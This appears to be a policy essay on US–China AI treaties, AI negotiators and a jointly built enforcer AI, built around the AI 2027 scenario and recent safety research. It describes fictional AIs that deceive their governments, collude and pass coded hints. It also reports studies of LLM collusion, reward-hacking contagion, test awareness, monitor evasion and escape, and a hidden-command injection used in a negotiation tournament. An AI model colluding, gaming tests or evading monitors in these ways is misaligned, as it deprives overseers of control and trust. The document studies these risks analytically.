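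The UN has so far created forums for discussing AI, but no agency to inspect it. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), all 193 member states were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that summer, which drew on a report from a new scientific panel. An agency with inspectors would be a much larger step, and Trump opposes global AI rules.

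### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone couldn't prevent a nuclear arms race, because the same materials and factories could serve power stations or bombs. An international authority would have to run all the dangerous facilities. Any country caught running its own would be in obvious breach, which is also the main advantage of a merged AI project. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

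Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the UN that June. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The US would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Soviet leaders also saw foreign inspectors and managers as a threat to their control of the Soviet economy. In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

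MacAskill's proposal has a similar problem with the order of concessions. China would have to stop training frontier models while a US-controlled project built superintelligence. China would then depend on American promises just as the US became much stronger.

Under Plan A, both sides would declare their chips and halt training as part of the same negotiation. This is easier than it would have been for the Baruch Plan in 1946, because both countries already have advanced AI and so each has something to give up. The Baruch Plan might still have failed with a better sequence of steps. Stalin already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one, and he may have been unwilling to accept any plan that kept him from getting the bomb.

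### Many companies, open research

One of Plan A's main aims is to spread power across more companies and countries, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. American and Chinese companies would keep training and selling their own models. Other countries would join the consortium with little or no real voting power. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth those AIs produce.

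*AI 2040 transparency plan* explains how companies could publish their research without releasing their weights. The companies would train models on shared research campuses, while separate data centres ran only approved models. On each campus, one database would hold the weights and other sensitive material, and no human could read it directly. A second would hold almost everything else, including code and the AIs' written reasoning, and anyone could request information from it. Anyone could also rent chips on the campus and run experiments on the latest models.

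Everything that left this way would go into a public record, and the connection would carry at most about one megabyte a second. The cap is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out a model. With the cap alone, a thief who could use the whole connection would need about 12 days to copy a model of a trillion bytes, and about 32 years to copy one a thousand times larger. The public record would add some protection, since other people could check it for signs of theft.

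Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports this degree of openness because of her experience with the current system. She works at METR, a group that assesses the risks of AI models, and recently ran a review of the danger that AI companies could lose control of their models. Her team had to plan its argument in advance and show how each question related to that danger. Company lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see all of them. When the team could consult more widely, other experts raised points it had missed. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without having the blueprints.

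With total research transparency, outsiders could discover problems that nobody thought to ask about. Regulators would not have to anticipate every loophole, because researchers at rival companies could see when someone was breaking the spirit of a rule. But Cotra thinks this would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the US would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

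Openness could also change what companies choose to research. Many researchers want AIs to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but a company might abandon this if it feared a competitor would do so first and gain an advantage. Under Plan A, the company could see that no competitor was trying to do this, and it would have to share any advantage it found.

The drawback is that secret projects could read the research too. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure site and auditors published edited reports, 47% would leak, mostly because people would remember what they had learned. Keeping researchers and auditors on the site and cutting off their communications would reduce the figure to 14%, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors.

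The group recommends total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. That choice is easier to defend because, by the group's own figures, edited reports would prevent less than a third of the leakage. The group acknowledges that transparency has another drawback, since companies might avoid safety research whose results could embarrass them.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would leave superintelligence to private companies. The government could take over the companies instead, and might win votes by doing so. In AI 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over private industry, to merge the leading American companies. If both Washington and Beijing did this, Plan A would become a deal between two national projects.

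Plan A could also give governments too much access to people's private conversations with AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan would reserve at most 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that guarantee not to keep users' data, and up to 100 billion, a million times as many, for services without that guarantee. The critique adds that neither government would face a penalty for dropping the privacy rules. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that competition among companies in several countries would make it harder for governments to abuse their power.

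## Negotiation by the two sides' AI systems

Diplomats in AI 2027 give up on joint institutions in December 2027. In the slowdown ending, the two countries' AIs reach a settlement seven months later. They first advise human delegates, then make a bargain that the Chinese government never learns about.

### The summit of June 2028

In AI 2027, American and Chinese officials meet in June 2028. Some of the Americans wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them, and the Chinese delegates have custom laptops that connect them to DeepCent-2. The officials go through the formalities, but the AIs steer the talks on both sides. Both governments have grown used to such help. As early as February, copies of Safer-3 were preparing full reports on the hundred questions American leaders seemed most likely to ask next. China's leaders distrusted their own AI at first, but it has since worked in their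 army and government and produced a great deal of evidence that it is reliable.

Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. China refuses to hand over the model's weights, so the US offers a set of tests that Safer-4 designed and China could run in its own data centres. Chinese officials tell older models to build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask whether DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests, and how long it has run security at the data centres. The conversation makes no further progress.

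Offering the tests was sensible, because China could check the American claim without revealing any secrets. But if the Americans were right, DeepCent-2 controlled the security of the computers that tested it. China could have avoided this problem by keeping one data centre out of DeepCent-2's reach, but it would have had to plan that before it had any reason to suspect the model. Chinese officials could also have dismissed a bad result, since a rival's AI had written the tests.

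### The secret offer

In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 directly and admits that it cares nothing for China. It does this deniably, perhaps through euphemisms and coded hints in public documents. Safer-4 understands the hints, but humans would have to take its word for what they mean. DeepCent-2 wants power, compute and certain kinds of information, and asks what Safer-4 will offer in return for its help.

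The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to each side's strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. In exchange for a few per cent more of the resources, DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet. The two AIs don't trust each other, so they rely on the jointly designed Consensus-1 to enforce both this bargain and the decoy treaty they write for the public.

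Because Safer-4 reports all this, the White House knows that China's AI has betrayed its government. It has little reason to warn Chinese leaders, because the betrayal benefits the US and they have already dismissed one warning as a trick.

The scenario describes the division of space as more like a calculation than haggling, but it doesn't explain how the AIs learn each other's real strength. Each AI would gain by exaggerating its own strength, which is the problem Fearon identified in talks between governments. Superhuman intelligence might help an AI detect bluffs, but it would also make the other AI better at bluffing.

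### Two disloyal AIs

In the race ending, neither government has an honest AI. In November 2027, China's leader makes a last attempt at a deal between humans, offering unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that the US should not stop while it is winning, and he agrees. By December, almost everyone in government with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours every day.

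DeepCent-2 is the first to understand what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs then make a pact against the humans, which leads to the 2029 treaty.

Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice, playing down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests, and trading favours among politicians. AI 2027 notes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Much weaker AIs could therefore influence governments in the same way if officials relied on them as heavily.

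### Three jobs for a negotiating AI

The scenario gives its AI systems three jobs that a government could hand over separately. An adviser gives officials information and suggestions, a mediator proposes terms to both sides, and a delegate bargains with the power to commit its own side. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 are advisers at the summit. They act as mediators when they draft the public treaty, because both governments still have to approve it. They behave as delegates when they bargain over outer space, although neither government has asked them to.

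Each job creates a principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AIs that bargain on behalf of individual users, takes its standards from American law, which requires an agent to be loyal, stay within its authority, keep its principal's secrets and be candid. Most tests of negotiating AIs measure only how often they reach a deal and how much they gain, but an AI could reach a deal every time while breaking all of these duties.

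DeepCent-2 is an extreme example, since it negotiates a very popular treaty for Beijing while betraying China. Safer-4 is loyal to the White House and candid with it, but helps deceive everyone else. So even an AI that served its own government perfectly might be dangerous to the other party to a treaty.

| Job | What humans still decide | How a disloyal AI could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Every offer and reply | Choose which facts and options officials see |
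| Mediator | Whether to accept the proposed terms | Favour one side, or propose terms that benefit itself |
| Delegate | The instructions it starts with, and sometimes final approval | Trade its principal's interests for its own |

### Advisers in real diplomacy

Diplomats already use AI as an adviser. In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of Russia's president, said a negotiator could prepare for international talks by asking an AI to draft an agreement and then asking how to make the draft reflect Russia's position more fully, according to APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026). In 24 Kanal's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), a Ukrainian journalist took Dmitriev to mean a peace deal with Ukraine, but the remarks APN quoted don't mention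 one.

APN also noted that Dmitriev might not have meant a Russian AI, because he had recently described his conversations with Grok, an American one. A Russian envoy who asked Grok for help with a draft would be telling an American company's system what Russia wanted. The envoy also could not know whether the company had trained it to favour American interests.

Other known uses are more routine. In Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026), German foreign ministry official Raphael Leuner described government data labs that use AI to process large numbers of documents and support negotiations. Ten teams of American diplomats spent six hours building AI tools for training, including chatbots for negotiation practice, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think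 tank, has trained a model on peace treaties and news articles to help peace negotiators, but Guru describes such advanced uses as exploratory.

Small countries may gain the most from AI negotiating tools. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, for example, involved 55,000 public comments and the positions of 193 countries (Digital Watch, *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, 2026), which is a lot for a small delegation to follow. Sambou Kinteh, a Gambian official who tried an AI tool for climate talks, said it felt like having someone else in the room (World Economic Forum, *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, 2025). But *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* (NYU Center on International Cooperation) raises the concern that if every delegation uses similar tools, they may all start to frame problems in the same way. Small countries might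 also have to rent their AI systems from the US or China, which would each use their own models.

None of these examples involves an AI with the authority to commit a government. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* expects AI to remain a tool in diplomats' hands in the short term. Results like those in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) could create pressure to give it more authority. In that study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that could move for the player, who had no veto.

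The players liked the adviser best, with 44% choosing it in the survey afterwards and only 19% choosing the delegate. But only the delegate seemed to increase a group's total gains. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, groups without AI had scored 0.54 in an earlier experiment, and access to the delegate added about 0.08. The increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

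Zhu and colleagues think the adviser failed to help because players changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip. Time pressure may also have contributed, since players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI used more than ten of them.

The AI in the game aimed only to increase the player's winnings. When an AI may have other aims, an official who often rejects its advice provides some protection, even though a government might conclude from the game that such officials get in the way. That protection disappears in AI 2027's race ending, where officials almost always do what Agent-5 recommends. By mid-2028 Agent-5 acts on its own in most matters, and the permission it still needs for high-level decisions is a formality.

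### Mediators who please both sides

Researchers have tested AI mediators mostly on ordinary people who disagree. Tessler and colleagues built the best-known one, the Habermas Machine, at Google DeepMind. People first wrote their opinions on a social or political question. The AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study of 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also often moved closer together.

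The researchers trained the Habermas Machine to win as much approval from the group as possible. That goal is reasonable for a low-stakes discussion but would be risky for a treaty, because the mediator would learn to write terms that people like, whether or not the terms are good for them. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, people in both countries are delighted with a treaty that conceals the betrayal of China.

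Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied a more heated conflict. Each participant played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, and an AI played the angry buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The AI mediator was better than the humans at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs, such as a refund in exchange for withdrawing a bad review. The evidence that it led to better deals was weaker. The human mediators were online recruits with no special training, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would compare with an experienced diplomat.

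The mediators in this experiment could see how much each side cared about each issue. Washington and Beijing would be reluctant to share that information, because a rival who learned the least they would accept could offer no more than that. An AI might infer it anyway. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI that talked to people before a mediation estimated their preferences with 36% less error than human mediators did. This skill would make an honest mediator more useful but would also increase the danger from one that secretly served the other side.

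Neither the US nor China would accept an AI mediator trained by the other. AI 2027 avoids this problem by having the two countries' AIs write the treaty together, so that each government has to trust only its own AI. China loses everything in the slowdown ending because its AI is disloyal, and both countries lose everything in the race ending.

### Delegates in a tournament

Companies have gone further than governments in letting AI bargain on its own. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using an automated system in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that were too small to justify a human negotiator's time. To find out which methods work, the researchers held a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every AI negotiator faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over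 the sale of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

Much of the usual advice for human negotiators also worked for AIs. Friendly negotiators reached more deals but got less out of each one. Dominant negotiators got more for themselves when they made a deal, with some loss of total gain. The best all-round entry made the AI prepare carefully before it spoke. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, ranked near the top for both total gains and its own share, and left its opponents satisfied.

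The entry that was best at claiming value for itself hid commands in its messages that made the opposing AI reveal its bargaining position, and then pressed for terms at least that good. The trick wouldn't work on a person, and the entry's opponents rated the experience among the worst in the tournament. A government would therefore have to worry that even a perfectly loyal delegate could be easy to fool. The best all-round entry included defences against this kind of attack, but a superhuman rival could presumably invent new attacks.

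All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and none had goals beyond its instructions. The tournament therefore shows how instructions affect bargaining, but it can't show whether an AI would betray the person who gave them. It also suggests that AIs can miss available deals, unlike the two superintelligences in AI 2027, which seem to find every one automatically.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that the central question for a company is whether its AI advances the company's interests, not whether it bargains like a human. A company can check this by comparing thousands of small contracts, but a government may sign only one treaty on superintelligence, so it could discover a systematic fault in its AI too late.

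### Why a good treaty proves little

In the earlier illustration, racing is worth 0.56 of the prize to the US and 0.24 to China. Two loyal AIs might divide the whole prize between the countries, but colluding AIs might keep some for themselves.

| Outcome | US | China | The AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, on average | 0.56 | 0.24 | Nothing |
| Treaty from loyal AIs | 0.66 | 0.34 | Nothing |
| Treaty from colluding AIs | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

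Both governments would prefer the colluding AIs' treaty to racing, and neither would see anything wrong with it. They would know they were losing 0.12 of the prize only if they knew a better treaty was possible, and the colluding AIs would be best placed to tell them that. The problem is worse in the race ending, because Consensus-1 eventually takes back everything the treaty promised.

An attractive treaty could give a government more reason to suspect the AI that negotiated it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI is disloyal. A loyal AI finds an excellent treaty only half the time, because sometimes none exists, while a disloyal AI can always produce one that looks excellent. If the government receives a treaty that looks excellent, it should raise its estimate of disloyalty to about 33%, since 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

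The government could ask for a second opinion, but a copy of the same AI would probably share its faults. An older model might be loyal but unable to understand the treaty, or might depend on computers that the newer AI controls, as in China's failed test. Tools for looking inside an AI could also mislead. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a tool that gives the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

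Governments have always run a similar risk with human envoys. A foreign ministry manages it by having other people read the cables, talk to the other side and question the result. The ministry loses this protection if one AI advises the envoy, drafts the treaty and writes the assessment. Lawyers could still check every clause of the public text, but in both endings of AI 2027 the betrayal lies in an agreement outside it.

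### Do today's AIs collude?

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether AIs would accept an offer to join a secret alliance in two four-player games. In one, players bluff about their cards and can challenge each other's claims. In the other, they pick apples and keep a shared river clean. An AI could accept either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic advice for the pair. The AI was told that this was unfair to the other players, and it was free to refuse.

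Ten of the twelve models accepted both the private channel and the secret advice at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused both. When the researchers described the same tools in neutral words, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the secret advice about half the time, while Qwen accepted the private channel 58% of the time and the secret advice 90% of the time. A government that tested its AI by openly asking it to collude might therefore see it refuse and not realize that it would accept the same tools if they were described differently.

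The secret advice in the bluffing game resembles the pact in AI 2027's race ending. The advice was for partners not to challenge each other's claims, even when they suspected a bluff, and to challenge the other players instead. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 likewise have an interest in not challenging each other's lies to the humans.

An alliance needed the consent of both players, and some failed because one player refused. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret advice but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts led to an alliance. A single honest AI can therefore block a plot if the plotter picks it as a partner. In AI 2027, Safer-4 is loyal but joins the plot anyway, because the plot benefits its own side.

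The players in these games had no government or employer to betray. Most had instructions to win, and accepting help was a good way to win. When the researchers removed those instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the private channel. The experiment is good evidence that many current AIs will accept an unfair advantage when they have a goal to pursue, but not that they have secret goals of their own.

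Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how misconduct spreads among AI agents. This matters for negotiation because an AI delegation would probably consist of thousands of copies that share their work, with some checking the others. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, Vaid set programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, but it could report the fault instead.

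One OpenAI model cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw them cheated too.

Warnings from honest agents were more effective, especially early on. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But when the record showed that a cheat had already been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

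The agents may have copied the cheat simply because it showed them how to pass the test, and Vaid studied only programming. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, a ministry that tested a single copy of its AI could badly misjudge how a delegation of copies would behave.

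### Limits on a superhuman negotiator

An AI with a secret long-term goal would be much harder to study than the ones in these experiments. Today's models often accept an unfair offer and write that it is unfair. A superhuman AI that aimed to betray its government would refuse the offer in a test and accept it only when the gain was large and discovery was unlikely. Researchers who ran the same experiments on DeepCent-2 might therefore find no collusion.

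Some precautions don't depend on detecting disloyalty. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* gives each AI two limits, one for what it may accept on its own and another for what it must ask about first. In 30% of its cases, the user tightens the limits partway through. In US–China talks, an AI might be free to agree on inspection dates but have to ask before changing the number of chips. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving people a short period to veto what a delegate has done. These rules would catch an AI that openly exceeded its authority, but they wouldn't reveal a side deal it never reported.

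To prevent side deals, the two governments could ban their AIs from communicating directly. DeepCent-2's coded hints would get around a simple ban because they could appear in any public document. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses software that rewords Safer-1's reasoning to disrupt hidden messages. As a partial solution, officials could use the same method to reword everything the negotiating AIs sent each other. This would often remove subtle hints, but it would also remove some of the precision that a treaty needs.

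A government could also have a weaker AI negotiate for it, one whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain's Safer-2, available by early 2028, is loyal and transparent in this way. American officials could follow its thinking at the summit, but it would be bargaining against the far more capable DeepCent-2.

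## A jointly built AI that enforces the treaty

After signing a treaty, each government still needs a reason to believe that the other will keep to it. In Plan A, that reason comes from inspections and the threat to destroy chips. In both endings of AI 2027, the two countries' AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, and give it most of the computing power on both sides so that it can enforce the treaty.

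In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1's first duty is to enforce the treaty, even over any order people give it later. Its designers intend this duty to survive any attempt at retraining. The AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. America and China then replace their old chips with the new ones at the same pace, while each checks the other's progress.

In the race ending, Consensus-1's intended goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish, which is much broader than enforcing a treaty. An AI with its own view of what was good for both countries might try to influence almost every decision, while one that only enforced a treaty could leave people to decide whatever the treaty didn't cover.

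Appendix P of AI 2027 explains why rivals might prefer a jointly built AI to ordinary inspections. They wouldn't need goodwill, because a country that broke the treaty would have to fight an AI running on its own soil. They also wouldn't have to find every chip, because once Consensus-1 ran most of a country's infrastructure, it would search for secret data centres there and expose them. Under Plan A, any chips that investigators miss remain a worry for years.

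### Breaking the treaty halfway

The changeover is the dangerous period because each country still has many of its old chips. In the appendix's example, a country that breaks the treaty when 30% of the chips have been replaced would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's at the same time.

This would deter both sides if they were equally powerful. If each had 50 units of compute, a cheater would have 35 units on its side and 65 against it. But in AI 2027 the US has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China has 10–12%. The table applies the appendix's argument to shares of 70 and 12. This illustrative calculation is not from the scenario, and it treats compute as a rough measure of fighting strength.

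| Chips replaced in both countries | If the US cheats: units for / against it | If China cheats: units for / against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 / 12 | 12 / 70 |
| 10% | 63 / 19 | 11 / 71 |
| 30% | 49 / 33 | 8 / 74 |
| 41% | 41 / 41 | 7 / 75 |
| 50% | 35 / 47 | 6 / 76 |
| Two thirds | 23 / 59 | 4 / 78 |

With 30% of chips replaced, an American government that broke the treaty would still be stronger than everything against it. But its advantage would have shrunk from nearly six to one to about three to two, and part of the fighting would be at home, so cheating would be less attractive. If the stronger country has A units and the weaker one B, the two sides reach parity when the share of chips replaced is (A − B) ÷ 2A, about 41% here. If the changeover took a year at a steady pace, China would need some other protection for the first five months.

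For the appendix's example to work at 30%, the weaker country needs at least 40% as much compute as the stronger one. Plan A's projected shares for 2040, 35% for the US and 20% for China, would meet that condition, with parity at about 21%. Only near-equality would deter both sides from the start.

Two unequal countries could stagger the changeover instead. The US might replace 41% of its chips before China replaced any. China couldn't exploit this, because it would still have 12 units against the US's 70 after those chips were replaced.

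Replacing its chips first would also give the US some insurance against Consensus-1 being secretly loyal to China. Until the US had replaced 41% of its chips, its remaining old chips would at least match its new ones and all of China's chips combined. After that, the US could no longer win by cheating, but it also couldn't recover if Consensus-1 betrayed it.

All of this assumes that the converted chips could be used against the host government. A government that controlled the power station could switch them off. With 30% of its chips replaced, the US would then have 49 units against China's 12, and it would stay ahead until it had replaced 83%. Consensus-1 can therefore deter its host only if it can stop the host from cutting its power. That is plausible in AI 2027, where AIs direct factories and advise armies by mid-2028, but it means giving up the most basic safeguard against a faulty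 AI.

The order in which chips are replaced matters as well as the number, because a government that planned to cheat would first replace the chips that run its chatbots and leave those that control its drones until last. A treaty would have to fix that order, and inspectors would need to know what each data centre is used for.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied a much simpler version of this idea, in which each player in a game submits a computer program to make its move, and each program can read the other's code.

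Suppose two countries must each decide whether to slow down or race. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.

Now suppose each country submits a program that slows down if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. Both programs slow down, and each country gets 3. A country that submits anything else will face a rival that races, so it can get at most 1. Neither country has a reason to change its program, even though they play the game only once and no court enforces the result. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone.

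Comparing code letter by letter is fragile, since two programs that differed by a single space would race. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Rivals could write such programs separately. AI 2027 uses a simpler solution, in which both countries run the same program.

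In Tennenholtz's game, a player can't take back its move after submitting its program, but a government with old chips or a power switch can back out of the treaty. The players also understand their programs, which may be a few lines long, while Consensus-1 might have trillions of weights. Inspectors could confirm that both countries had exactly the same weights and still not know whether the AI would keep the peace, favour one side or turn on both.

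### From a Spec to a treaty

The appendix acknowledges that nobody could build Consensus-1 today, but argues that the design will be easy once researchers have solved alignment. OpenBrain trains its models on a "Spec", a written statement of the goals and principles they should have. According to the appendix, anyone who can align a superintelligence to a Spec "can align it to a Treaty".

A treaty should be easier in one respect, because it covers less. A limit on chips and a ban on certain weapons take fewer words than a description of how an AI should behave in every situation.

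But a developer can revise a Spec. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain develops Safer-2 by training many misaligned models, reading their reasoning to find out what went wrong, and trying again. The designers of Consensus-1 can also experiment with earlier versions, but if it works as planned, nobody can correct it after it takes control, so they have to get it right before then.

A treaty also has two authors who distrust each other. When the two sides can't agree on precise words, diplomats sometimes choose vague ones and leave the argument for later. The US and Russia spent five years arguing over whether one missile violated the INF Treaty. Consensus-1 would have to settle such a question itself, and a government that thought Consensus-1 had misread the text could not appeal.

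Finally, the premise doesn't specify who aligns the AI. In AI 2027, Agent-4 learns how to set its successor's goals and passes on its own. Consensus-1, in the race ending, is likewise a technical success, because the two AIs that designed it gave it exactly the goals they wanted. The humans who approved it had no way to discover those goals.

### Which AI is running, and what it wants

To trust Consensus-1, each government would have to know that the new chips were running the agreed model and that the model had the agreed goals. Governments could verify the first condition with the methods for checking declared chips. A chip can be made to start only if the model's weights match an approved code, and inspectors can re-run samples of the chip's work.

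The AI's goals are much harder to check. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model better behaved or merely better at the tests. Cotra thinks people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety as if the science were further along than it is.

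Anthropic's safety claims, which METR reviewed in October, illustrate the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. It rates each argument individually as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

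The argument also depends on how capable the models are. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but nobody could assume this of a superintelligence. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR based its verdict mainly on the AI's limited ability, and that reasoning would not apply to Consensus-1, which is a superintelligence. Rivals would also not accept the terms of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and had to let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. China would hardly hand control of its chips to an AI after reading an American summary of the evidence, and the US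 would demand just as much evidence from China.

### Models that suspect a test

Two governments could test a draft of Consensus-1 by putting it in realistic situations where it has chances to overlook a violation or favour one side. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in a similar way in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, giving them opportunities to sabotage safety research while they acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

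Such a test reveals little if the AI recognises it, so Souly and colleagues also studied whether models could tell a test from real use. Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs of one pre-release evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

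A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the suspicion mattered. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

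Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a draft of Consensus-1 is disloyal. A loyal AI would always pass a test. A disloyal AI that suspected it might be in a test 96% of the time, and behaved well whenever it did, would pass 96% of the time. One clean result should therefore lower the government's estimate only to about 19%. More tests would help if the AI's suspicions came and went at random, but a superintelligence planning a betrayal would probably be suspicious every time.

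A misaligned AI could wait to act until it had proof that it was not in a test. Control of most of the chips in two countries would be good proof, and testers couldn't easily fake it. Good behaviour after the changeover would not show that the AI was safe either. In the race ending, Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it attacks because it can improve its chances by gathering more power, and people trust it more with every quiet week.

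Asking the AI about its intentions isn't a reliable alternative. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

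This means an AI could explain a treaty correctly to both governments and then break it, though it isn't evidence that Mythos 5 had a secret plan. An enforcer with the same fault might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise and respond recklessly.

### Reading an AI's reasoning

OpenBrain builds models that think in English so that it doesn't have to rely on tests alone. One of them, Safer-1, is misaligned but can't plot much without the researchers noticing. Two governments might insist that Consensus-1 think in English too.

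*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AIs are weakening, some of them faster than expected. One of these properties is that AIs need to write out their reasoning. AISI tested this by giving models maths problems without letting them write out their working. 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down can also do some of its planning that way.

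Monitors can watch what an AI does instead of what it writes. In AISI's least protected simulated environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and Anthropic's safeguards were off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

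AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "Alignment is not solved" and treats monitoring as more important for that reason. Monitoring can protect people from a flawed AI only if they can stop the AI when monitoring detects a problem. For Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty against governments, its designers would have to remove that ability, at least from each government acting alone.

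### A rival's hand in the design

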